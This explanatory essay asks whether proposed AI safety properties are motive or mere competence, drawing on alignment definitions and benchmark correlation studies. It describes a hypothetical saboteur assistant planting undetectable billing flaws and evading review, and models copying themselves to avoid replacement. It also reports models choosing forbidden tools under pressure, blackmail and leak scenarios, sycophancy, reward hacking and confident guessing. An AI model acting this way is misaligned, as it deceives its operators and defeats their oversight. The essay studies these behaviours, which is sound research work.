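# Which Proposed AI Safety Properties Are Really General Competence?

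## What separates a safety property from a capability

Researchers have proposed several properties that might help keep AI systems from causing serious harm. One is calibration, which means that when a system reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Others are awareness of one's own fallibility, causal reasoning, honesty, and robustness to unusual or hostile inputs. All of these are good in a system that is trying to help, but several look a lot like plain competence, which helps a system pursue whatever aim it has.

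Suppose two equally skilled AI assistants maintain a company's billing software. One is trying to keep the software working, and the other is trying to plant a flaw that lets money leak out unnoticed. Both are overconfident about nearly everything, including their own code and what a human reviewer will spot. The developer then trains both until their confidence matches how often they are right. The helpful assistant can now tell which of its changes are shaky, and it sends those to the reviewer. The saboteur can now tell which of its flaws the reviewer would probably catch, so it plants a different one. The training improved both assistants in the same way, but it left the company safer with the first and worse off with the second.

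### Capability, propensity and alignment

The two assistants have the same capabilities and different propensities. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability as, roughly, something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a behavioural tendency. A model that knows how to talk someone through building a bioweapon but refuses to do it has the capability without the propensity.

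Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed in 2018 to call an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he called this property "intent alignment". The definition covers the AI's motives but not its knowledge or ability, so an aligned assistant can still misread an instruction, miss a side effect, or even build a misaligned successor by accident. Teaching the assistant more about the world makes it better at its job but, by this definition, doesn't make it more aligned.

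His own example is an assistant that believes its operator likes apples and goes out to buy some, when in fact the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts this assistant as aligned. It was trying to do "what the operator wants" under that description, and it was wrong about what that was. (He also grants that the word loses its grip at very low capability. If a system cannot even recognise its operator, there may be no sense in asking whose side it is on.)

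Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, draws the distinction differently in his essay *What is the alignment problem?* He calls a system capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. Any failure is then a capability problem, an alignment problem or both. An advantage of these definitions is that they are about performance, which people can observe. But establishing misalignment requires first showing that the system could have done better, which Leike admits is usually very hard. For example, when a customer service representative fails to answer a question, the caller can't easily tell whether the representative doesn't know the answer or has been told not to give it.

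The two definitions classify some relevant cases differently. Suppose the assistant that bought apples had access to the operator's old receipts, all for oranges, but never looked at them. Leike's definition seems to make that an alignment failure, since the assistant could have done better, while Christiano's still makes it an honest mistake. Or suppose the billing saboteur does flawless work for a year while it waits for a chance to do damage. It is aligned during that year by Leike's definition, because it does each task as well as it can, but misaligned the whole time by Christiano's. Christiano's definition is better for sorting properties into motive and competence, so "alignment" below has his meaning.

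### Why competence does not settle aims

The saboteur is only worth worrying about if skill and bad aims can go together. The standard argument that they can comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named it the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it does not imply that giving an intelligent system a chosen goal would be easy.

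Several philosophers have objected to this, and Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* reviews their objections. Müller and Cannon argue that a system better than humans at all reasoning would also be better at moral reasoning, and so could see that making paperclips is not a worthwhile purpose. Dung replies that the system could see this without being motivated to act on it. If its only final goal were making paperclips, it might write excellent ethics papers and still have no reason, from its own point of view, to adopt a goal that would lead to fewer paperclips.

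Railton's objection is harder to dismiss because it concerns what is likely, while the orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. He suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and to its other features may depend on each other, so a highly capable system would tend to acquire both abilities. Dung's better evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Developers can train a system to excel at collecting almost any reward they specify, including badly specified ones; some game-playing systems learned to circle endlessly and pick up points without playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether the broad abilities of a superintelligence could also develop under just any reward. So the orthogonality thesis looks sound as a claim about what could exist, but how often skill and bad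 aims will coincide in practice is an empirical question.

### Accidents, misuse and misaligned goals

"Safer" can mean at least three things, depending on where the harm comes from. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sorts harms by which party, if any, has bad intent. In a mistake, no one has bad intent. For example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. In misuse, the user has bad intent, as when a hacker gets an AI system's help with an attack on infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, for instance by giving confident answers that it knows are wrong but that pass human checking. The paper adds structural risks, which arise from many parties interacting with no single one at fault. These areas overlap, since a misaligned system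 might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights.

A pure capability reduces some of these risks and increases others. It reduces mistakes, and Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among their four main remedies for them. But it also makes the system more useful to the hacker. And it makes a system with bad aims more effective, partly because, as Bostrom points out, a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that staying in operation or protecting its current goals would serve its ends. So a property can improve safety by reducing mistakes without improving alignment.

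Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from AI mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because testing and other standard engineering practices work well when there is no adversary. If they are right, a property that only prevents mistakes would do little to prevent the worst outcomes, though it might still prevent most everyday damage.

Alignment does not guarantee safety. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that a would-be dictator has little use for a powerful AI that ignores orders and needs an aligned one instead. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though in principle an alignment method need not do so.

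Telling accidents from misaligned goals is difficult in practice, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, made an interesting attempt to do it with numbers. They ran a model on the same task many times (usually at least 30) and split its error into bias, the part that repeats from run to run, and variance, the part that changes:

error = bias² + variance

The main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where the model goes wrong in the same way every time, as a system pursuing the wrong goal might, to 1, where its errors have no consistent direction.

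Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025, on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their failures became. Even among runs on the same science or coding problem, those of above-median length were more incoherent than shorter ones, with nearly the same accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers conclude that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

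I̶t̶ is less clear that the measure tracks aims.

Suppose a model passes a coding task's only unit test with probability p, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, with 1 as the target. The average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). Incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is therefore p. A model that passes 90% of the time has an incoherence of 0.9, and a model that always fails has an incoherence of 0. In this case incoherence is the pass rate and carries no information about motive. With many tests, it becomes an average of pass rates that gives more weight to the tests the model fails most. This does not explain the finding about length, since accuracy barely differed between the long and short runs. A persistent misconception about chemistry also counts as bias, though it is not a goal, and a saboteur that varied its methods to avoid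 detection would count as variance.

### Three tests

Three tests help to sort a proposed property. Their names here are not standard in the field, though researchers use versions of all three.

In the goal-swap test, we imagine giving the property to a system with bad goals and consider whether the system becomes less dangerous, more dangerous or neither. Private calibration fails the test in the billing assistants example because it made the saboteur worse for the company. A disposition to accept shutdown without resisting would pass, since it limits the harm a system can do whatever its goals are. The test takes little effort and needs no working system, but it can mislead in two ways. If Railton is right that some abilities and some values grow together, the swapped system may be one that training would rarely produce. The result also depends on whose goals we swap. If the AI stays obedient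 but its operator has bad goals, intent alignment itself makes matters worse, which is Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's point about the dictator.

The scaling test checks whether a property improves as models become more generally capable, without work aimed at it. Researchers can run it on real models by measuring how closely safety scores follow general capability scores. A close match suggests that the property will improve without targeted work, or that the benchmark actually measures general competence. It doesn't show that the property is useless or unrelated to motive. Developers often give their largest models the most safety training, so that training may account for some of the improvement with scale. A capable model with bad aims may also be better at recognising a safety test and behaving well on it. Average scores can also be misleading, because error-incoherence in the Qwen3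 results follows opposite trends on easy and hard questions, and these could cancel out if the questions were pooled.

The intervention test is the most direct and the most expensive. Researchers train a system for the property, hold its capability fixed, and check whether it acts differently when its aims conflict with its operators' aims. If a system that sabotages its operators' work still does so after calibration training, only with better judgement, then the training did not change its alignment. It is hard to train one property without changing a system's other abilities, and a null result means little if the system had no conflicting aims to begin with. Good conduct is also hard to interpret, because a system may behave well only because it lacks the ability to do otherwise, which is the reverse of Leike's problem.

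The result of an intervention test also depends on how the experimenter presents the conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise the common practice of describing a scenario to a language model and asking what it would do. In one of their examples, the experimenter tells the model that its company will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, points out that it could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it will. An agent actually working inside that company would see lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a chatty email that mentions an update in passing. It would have to work out that it had a choice to make. They argue that answers to the question are unlikely to represent what the agent would do, though they call their evidence preliminary and treat the matter as open. An intervention test that relies on such questions could therefore seem to show a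 change in conduct when only the model's answers have changed.

Some properties will get a mixed verdict because they depend on both competence and motive. In Christiano's apples and oranges example, an aligned assistant should decide whether to ask which fruit the operator prefers, given how much the choice matters, how sure it already is and how annoying the question would be. Doing that well takes calibration, because an assistant that is wrongly certain never asks. The assistant must also want to get the operator what they want. The billing saboteur could be just as well calibrated, but it would ask only when a question helped it avoid detection. A developer who trains only the competence therefore gets the behaviour only from systems that were already trying to help.

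### Can anyone draw the line?

This assumes that motivation and competence are separable, which researchers disputed as soon as Christiano proposed his definition. Rohin Shah, later first author on the Google DeepMind paper on kinds of harm, gave the best-known defence of separating them. The usual alternative was to define the right behaviour exactly and then build a system that optimises for it. Shah thought this was brittle because a powerful optimiser will exploit even a small error in the definition, while a well-meaning but somewhat incompetent system should mostly make small mistakes. He also noted that people are sometimes motivated to help one another, but nobody knows how to derive the optimal behaviour for someone else's goals. The split also leaves room for the system to ask questions as it works. Shah conceded that the split was imprecise and informal, and that a well-meaning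 system could still cause a catastrophe, for example by building a misaligned successor.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, agreed with most of this but objected to how it classified certain problems. It treats helping people understand their own values, and protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems, as matters of competence. Dai thought both were as urgent as any problem of motivation. A well-meaning AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral judgement failed to keep up, or could persuade them with compelling but wrong arguments that it sincerely believed.

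Shah replied that a well-motivated system would realise that it should help people work out their values, and would avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they had done so. Dai answered that what counts as irreversible depends on what one values, so a system deeply unsure about values could find almost any action suspect. Shah was less optimistic about manipulation, since defending against it takes real skill, but he thought that problem was further off. Christiano agreed that a definition should not be used to settle research priorities and regretted having written as though it could. Dai seems to have the better argument, because showing that a property is a form of competence does not show how badly the world needs it.

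Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, challenged the distinction between safety properties and capabilities. Her example was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their behaviour. If the method rests on bad assumptions about how people behave, the system may infer an entirely wrong goal and pursue it. One could say that this system is trying to do what the user wants but is mistaken, or that it is trying to do something else. Kosoy argued that the choice between these descriptions depends on how an observer interprets the algorithm, not on the algorithm alone.

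Shah answered that the system she described is not aligned, though he acknowledged that the distinction is fuzzy and thought most cases would be fairly clear with full information. One way to make them clearer is to ask what happens when the user objects. The apple-buyer buys oranges once it is told about them, whereas a system that has fixed on a wrong goal carries on, and calling that system merely mistaken explains very little about what it will do next. This test doesn't settle every case, because a system's bad assumptions might also lead it to discount the objection. The later paper by Shah and colleagues also leaves the boundary unclear. It defines misalignment as *knowingly* causing harm against the developer's intent, but stretches "knowingly" to cover a model that training has taught to believe sincerely that the developer is wrong and some harmful action is good.

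Dai also raised the case of a perfect imitation of a kind but careless human, with access to a very powerful question-answering machine. The imitation asks an unsafe question, and the machine responds by working towards some harmful end. Shah at first called this a failure of competence, since the imitation never wanted the harm. Dai pointed out that the system as a whole was no longer trying to help anyone. Christiano held that the combined system is not aligned in situations where the human would ask such questions, which makes alignment depend on the situation as well as the system. An intervention test run in only one kind of situation could then pass a system that would fail in another.

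## How closely safety scores follow general capability

The scaling test needs many models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with rules for scoring the answers. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected such scores in *Safetywashing*. They were worried that when a developer trains a bigger model and its safety scores rise along with all its other scores, the developer may misleadingly advertise this as progress on safety. They call this safetywashing, even when it isn't deliberate. To find out which safety benchmarks allow it, they measured how closely each one follows general capability.

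### Calculating a capability correlation

The main analysis started with a table of scores, with a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Rescaling every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 kept benchmarks with more spread-out scores from counting for more.

Next they reduced each row to one number. They used the first principal component of the table, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. If B is the rescaled table and PC₁ is the list of weights, then for model i:

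capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the table, because a model that does well on one capability benchmark usually does well on the others. One of the researchers later said a plain average would probably have led to very similar conclusions.

Finally, they took the same models' scores on a safety benchmark, arranged so that higher means safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between those scores and the capability scores. Spearman correlation uses only the order of the models. If there are n models with no ties, and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks, then:

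ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is +1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For example, here are five imaginary models, ranked from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) on capability and on two safety benchmarks:

| Model | Capability | First safety benchmark | Second safety benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 |
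| E | 5 | 4 | 2 |

On the first benchmark, only D and E are out of order. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = +0.9. On the second, they add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. If these patterns held for future models, a developer could expect to raise the score on the first benchmark, but not the second, just by building a stronger model.

Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so +0.9 becomes 90%. As an example of a high correlation, they cite the 81.5% between maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. Their capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. They treat anything below 40% as low.

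The 67.5% figure is probably slightly too low a threshold. It comes from comparing single benchmarks with each other, whereas the safety results compare a single benchmark with a composite of 12, which is less noisy. The 12 benchmarks correlate with that composite at between 61.5% and 89.7%, though this range is somewhat inflated because each benchmark is part of the composite. A safety benchmark with a correlation in the 80s looks like another capability benchmark by either standard, but one in the 60s is harder to classify.

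### Moral knowledge and moral conduct

Two benchmarks about ethics correlate with capability in opposite directions. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is morally acceptable in everyday situations, and it has a capability correlation of 82.2%. MACHIAVELLI scores models on how much harm they do and how much power they seek while playing text adventure games. Its correlation is −49.9%, meaning that more capable models tended to behave worse. This fits Dung's point that a system could write excellent ethics papers without wanting to act on them.

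The MACHIAVELLI figure needs some care, though. Ranks ignore the size of differences, and the models' scores on this benchmark were all fairly close together, so the worse conduct of the stronger models may not have been much worse. The correlation with the amount of computation used in training was also weaker, at −31.6%. (For ETHICS it was 81.6%, almost the same as the capability correlation.)

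Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge follow capability and tests of conduct don't, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measurement, because they found that plausible arguments were often a poor guide to the correlations. Even two versions of the questions in one bias benchmark, BBQ, can differ widely. In one version, the text doesn't contain enough information to answer, and a biased model fills the gap with a stereotype. That version has a correlation of −37.3% with general capability. In the other version, the text contains the answer, and the correlation is 76.8%. This second version is mostly a reading test, included in BBQ for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models.

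Scores on benchmarks called alignment benchmarks also followed capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations in place of human raters, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. This isn't surprising, because people like smart answers. Neither benchmark measures intent alignment, and both assistants in the billing example could score well on them.

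A strong negative correlation can also mean that a benchmark measures capability. In one set of tests, which covers knowledge useful for cyberattacks and for making biological and chemical weapons, models that know less score as safer. The correlations run from −81.1% to −87.5% because models that know more in general also know more about these subjects. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose with capability (81.2%), while sycophancy got worse (−66.8%). The results for calibration and for resistance to attacks depended on the measure.

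About half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The findings are from 2024 and cover openly downloadable models that are now old. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest capability score in the chat sample, just ahead of Llama-3 70B.

### What the correlation can't show

A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the paper, objected that the method may reveal more about the history of AI than about the benchmarks. A high correlation could come from the extra safety training that newer, more capable models have probably had, and it could change whenever developers train their models differently. If developers began removing knowledge of weapons from their strongest models, the correlation for the weapons tests would start to turn positive. Anyone who wanted a benchmark to look independent of capability could also pick models that had received unusual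 amounts of safety work.

One of the researchers replied that the correlations are indeed not causal and that they depend on the models and the choice of capability benchmarks, but defended them as a practical first guess at which safety problems will remain in stronger models. In the researcher's view, the method works best within a group of models built with the same mix of techniques.

The paper also has some evidence that safety training doesn't explain all of the correlations. Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to chat. If later training produced the correlations, they should mostly vanish in these models. The correlation for MT-Bench fell only from 78.7% to 64.2%, and the one for sycophancy barely changed. I still expect the objection to be stronger for recent models, which get far more training after the base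 stage.

Even a reliably high correlation doesn't prove that two things are the same. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Moral knowledge could likewise be distinct from general knowledge and still grow alongside it. This matters little for the scaling test, since the property improves unaided either way. But a high correlation can also mean that the benchmark measures the property poorly, as *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* acknowledges. The benchmark score might then rise without the property itself improving.

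A low correlation proves even less, because a benchmark that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero while measuring nothing. Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation is little evidence of a benchmark's quality.

### How the sample and the scoring rule change the answer

A correlation based on only a few models can also depend heavily on any one of them. In the example with five imaginary models, leaving one out changes the second benchmark's correlation from −0.3 to somewhere between −0.6 and 0, depending on which model is left out.

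Wang, Han and colleagues encountered this problem in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026). They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, though only five models completed AgentDojo. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks.

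Wang and colleagues measured capability by averaging standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Two years earlier, Ren and colleagues had examined GPQA as a safety benchmark because its creators had proposed it partly for research on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They found a 77.7% correlation between GPQA scores and general capability.

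Across seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge did worse on AgentHarm, which suggested a trade-off between the two safety benchmarks. The correlation was −0.64, but with 18 models it was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger in either direction. The link between recognising harmless records and general capability also weakened with more models. The correlation with MMLU was 0.85 across the first nine models and 0.16 across 20.

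The scoring rule matters as well. R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines precision (how many of the model's "unsafe" labels are right) with recall (how many of the unsafe records it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that labels every record unsafe would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, the share of records that really are unsafe. Its F1 would therefore be 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

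On R-Judge, F1 correlates with MMLU at +0.76. Scoring the same answers by the share of harmless records that a model recognises as harmless gives the +0.16 above. Depending on which score they chose, someone could use R-Judge to argue that recognising risk is just capability or that it has almost nothing to do with capability. The lower correlation doesn't make the second score a better test, since a model could get full marks by calling every record safe.

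### Doing the job and behaving well

Wang and colleagues also compared capability with two kinds of behaviour outside the four benchmarks. Capability correlated at +0.60 with success at 40 simulated customer service tasks for a shop. It correlated at −0.44 with restraint in 100 decisions from fictional scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone or leak information.

The −0.44 could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.85 to +0.09. The evidence that the two correlations differ is stronger. On the 20 models with both scores, the difference is 1.00, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48. In this sample, models that knew more tended to do the job better but showed no comparable tendency to behave better.

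When the researchers added newer models, the correlation with restraint weakened to −0.16 across all 40 models, with an interval from −0.54 to +0.22. Among the 19 new models it was +0.07. The change could be due to chance. They did not repeat the customer service tasks on the new models, so they couldn't check whether the contrast held up. They ran each model only once per benchmark and planned the later stages after seeing earlier results, so they call all of their analyses exploratory. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's complaint also applies to the scenarios, because a model's choice in a fictional story may not match what it would do at work.

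Incompetence can also make an agent look safe. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. This lowers the correlation between safety scores and capability.

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) designed *PropensityBench* to avoid this. They gave each agent a task and two tools, and told it that either would finish the job. One tool was safe. The instructions forbade the other and explained the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agent then received up to 12 messages that increased the pressure on it, such as a deadline or a threat to replace it. Both tools were easy to use, so the choice between them had little to do with skill.

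Under pressure, the 12 models chose the forbidden tool in 46.9% of scenarios on average, up from 18.6% before any pressure. OpenAI's o3 did so least often (10.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often (79.0%). When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the dangerous tool, the models almost always said no. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI show the same contrast between knowing what is right and acting on it, and here it appears within the same models and scenarios.

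Sehwag and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability across 12 models. Pearson correlation reflects the size of the differences between scores, not just their order. With 12 models, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.5 to +0.6, so the result doesn't rule out a fairly strong relation in either direction. They measured capability by Chatbot Arena rating, which Ren and colleagues had examined as an alignment benchmark.

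*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 570 long tasks with simulated tools. In some tasks, well-meaning users gave vague or mistaken instructions, and in others, users tried to trick the agent into doing harm. Agents that were better at following instructions generally behaved more safely in both kinds of task, although the researchers describe this trend without giving a coefficient.

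That trend is partly due to what the benchmark counts as unsafe, which includes doing subtasks in the wrong order and wasting resources through inefficient planning. These are mistakes in Shah and colleagues' sense, and more capable agents should make fewer of them. But agents still did badly when instructions left out something important. They tended to guess instead of asking, and their average safe rate on these tasks was only 7.35%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the safest agent overall, scored only 5.88%.

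Safety training probably explains much of the trend on tasks with malicious users. GPT-5 acted safely in 31.4% of these tasks and its successor, GPT-5.1, in 82.2%, a very large jump for one version. Chen and colleagues list safety tuning among the probable causes, along with better reasoning and instruction-following.

Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *HearsayBench*, show how the choice of comparison can reverse the impression. Their benchmark, from October 2026, has 400 requests for advice from people whose options are limited by things like war, statelessness or an abusive employer. The requests leave the limits unstated, and the model has to infer them. Another language model scores the answers from 1 to 5 on several scales, including whether following the advice would be physically and socially safe. (One scale is called "Capability", but it means whether the person could actually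 do what the model recommends.)

Within a family of models, better advice was often no safer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on whether the person could act on the advice, but 0.09 points lower on safety. From Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the score for advice the person could act on rose by 0.61, while safety rose by only 0.11. Across all 15 models, the published scores imply a rank correlation of about +0.87 between safety and the overall score, which excludes safety. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between weak and strong models. Among the eight models with the highest overall scores, it drops to about +0.14. Neither figure is strictly a capability correlation, since the overall score measures the quality of this kind of advice. But with any benchmark, a sample that includes very weak models can produce a high correlation that does little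 to predict the safety of the next frontier model.

### Differences between developers

The developer may explain some of the variation in conduct that capability doesn't. In Wang and colleagues' larger sample, o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar capability scores but avoided blackmail and leaks in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions, respectively. After adjusting for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the models' ranks. Within single developers, the correlation between capability and restraint ranged from +0.71 for five Anthropic models to −1.00 for four Mistral models. Those samples are tiny, and the researchers don't claim that the developer causes the difference. But we would expect this pattern if safety training matters and developers do it differently.

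The models that Sehwag and colleagues tested under pressure also differ by developer, but less consistently, so a model's developer is only a limited guide to its behavior. All three Gemini models chose the forbidden tool in more than two-thirds of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 12.2%. But the rates for OpenAI's four models ranged from 10.5% to 46.1%, and those for the two Qwen models were 22.9% and 75.2%.

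## Calibration: whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A calibrated model is right about as often as its confidence implies. That confidence can be a number the model writes beside its answer or the probability it assigns to the answer internally, and the two often differ.

### Two ways to score confidence

Suppose that a model gives some answers with confidence c, and that a fraction p of those answers are right. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error is the typical gap between p and c:

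RMS calibration error = √E[(p − c)²]

Here E means the average over all of the model's answers. Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so in practice researchers sort them into bins. Many papers report a close relative, the expected calibration error. It takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin and weights it by the bin's share of the answers:

expected calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

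where bin m holds nₘ of the N answers. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0 on both measures.

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, needs no bins. It compares each confidence with the outcome a, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = E[(c − a)²]

Lower is better here too. Among the answers with confidence c, a fraction p are right and contribute (1 − c)² each, and the rest are wrong and contribute c² each. Their average is therefore

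p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The calibration term, (p − c)², is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The refinement term, p(1 − p), is largest when the model is right half the time and disappears when it is always right. Here are three imaginary models, each of which states the same confidence every time:

| Model | Right | Says | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
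|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

C gets a much better score than B, even though B is perfectly calibrated and C always expresses complete certainty. Overconfidence worsens C's score by only 0.01, while B's lower accuracy makes its score 0.15 worse than A's.

The refinement term also depends on how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model D is right 60% of the time overall, like B, but gets 95% of the answers right in one half of the questions and 25% in the other, and states those percentages as its confidence. Its Brier score is about 0.12, half of B's. The two models are equally accurate and equally well calibrated, but D's confidence is much more useful because a user can see which half to distrust. Researchers measure this separation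 with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. B's AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level, and D's is about 0.86.

Real models behave much like A, B and C. For chat models answering MMLU questions, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier score and accuracy, but only 20.1% between RMS calibration error and accuracy. For base models the figures were 98.6% and 2.5%, and the pattern was similar for 44 image classifiers. These are correlations with accuracy on the same test, not with the general capability score. Ren and colleagues consider the Brier score reasonable for comparing calibration methods on a single model, but highly misleading for comparing models.

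They also found that chat models were worse calibrated than base models, with RMS calibration error 11.5% higher on average. Some part of the training that turns a base model into a chat model seems to worsen calibration.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) blames hallucination on the way developers grade models. The paper begins with base models, which learn by assigning probabilities to text. If such a model consistently gave its likeliest outputs too much probability, scaling those probabilities down would improve its training score, so training tends to remove the error. The paper's example is GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

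A base model with this kind of calibration can still make things up. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated base model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appeared exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It may represent its uncertainty accurately by spreading probability over many dates, but it still outputs a single date when it generates text.

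An assistant can also say "I don't know". When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns nothing, so even a wild guess is worth making. A model that always guesses will therefore rank higher than one that has the same knowledge but admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its rubric might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing made-up facts.

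Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering then earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p > k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set k/(1 + k) = t and solve for k:

k = t/(1 − t)

A 50% threshold needs a penalty of 1 point, a 75% threshold needs 3, and a 90% threshold needs 9. The paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which appears to be an error. Some human exams have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

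AI researchers have also penalised wrong answers before, but Kalai and colleagues want two changes. The instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering, because the best level of caution depends on the penalty, and a model can't adjust to a penalty that isn't stated. The mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on should also include these penalties, because a separate test for made-up facts won't do much if every other test still rewards bluffing. Researchers could then check whether a model answers more selectively as the stated threshold rises, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration.

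The argument shows that an incentive to guess exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. It also suggests that some confident errors come from a propensity to guess as well as from ignorance, since a model could have a fair idea that it is guessing and answer anyway.

### Training models to report their confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually has the same flaw as the tests, because the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried to fix this by having the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracting a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

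reward = a − (q − a)²

By the decomposition above, an answer with a probability p of being right earns on average

p − (p − q)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (p − q)²

For any given answer, the expected score is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. The expected score is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. So a model can't raise its expected score by giving up accuracy to look well calibrated.

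Not every scoring rule has this property. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. The logarithmic score, another standard measure of forecasts, can still favor deliberately wrong answers even with the reward for correctness added. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

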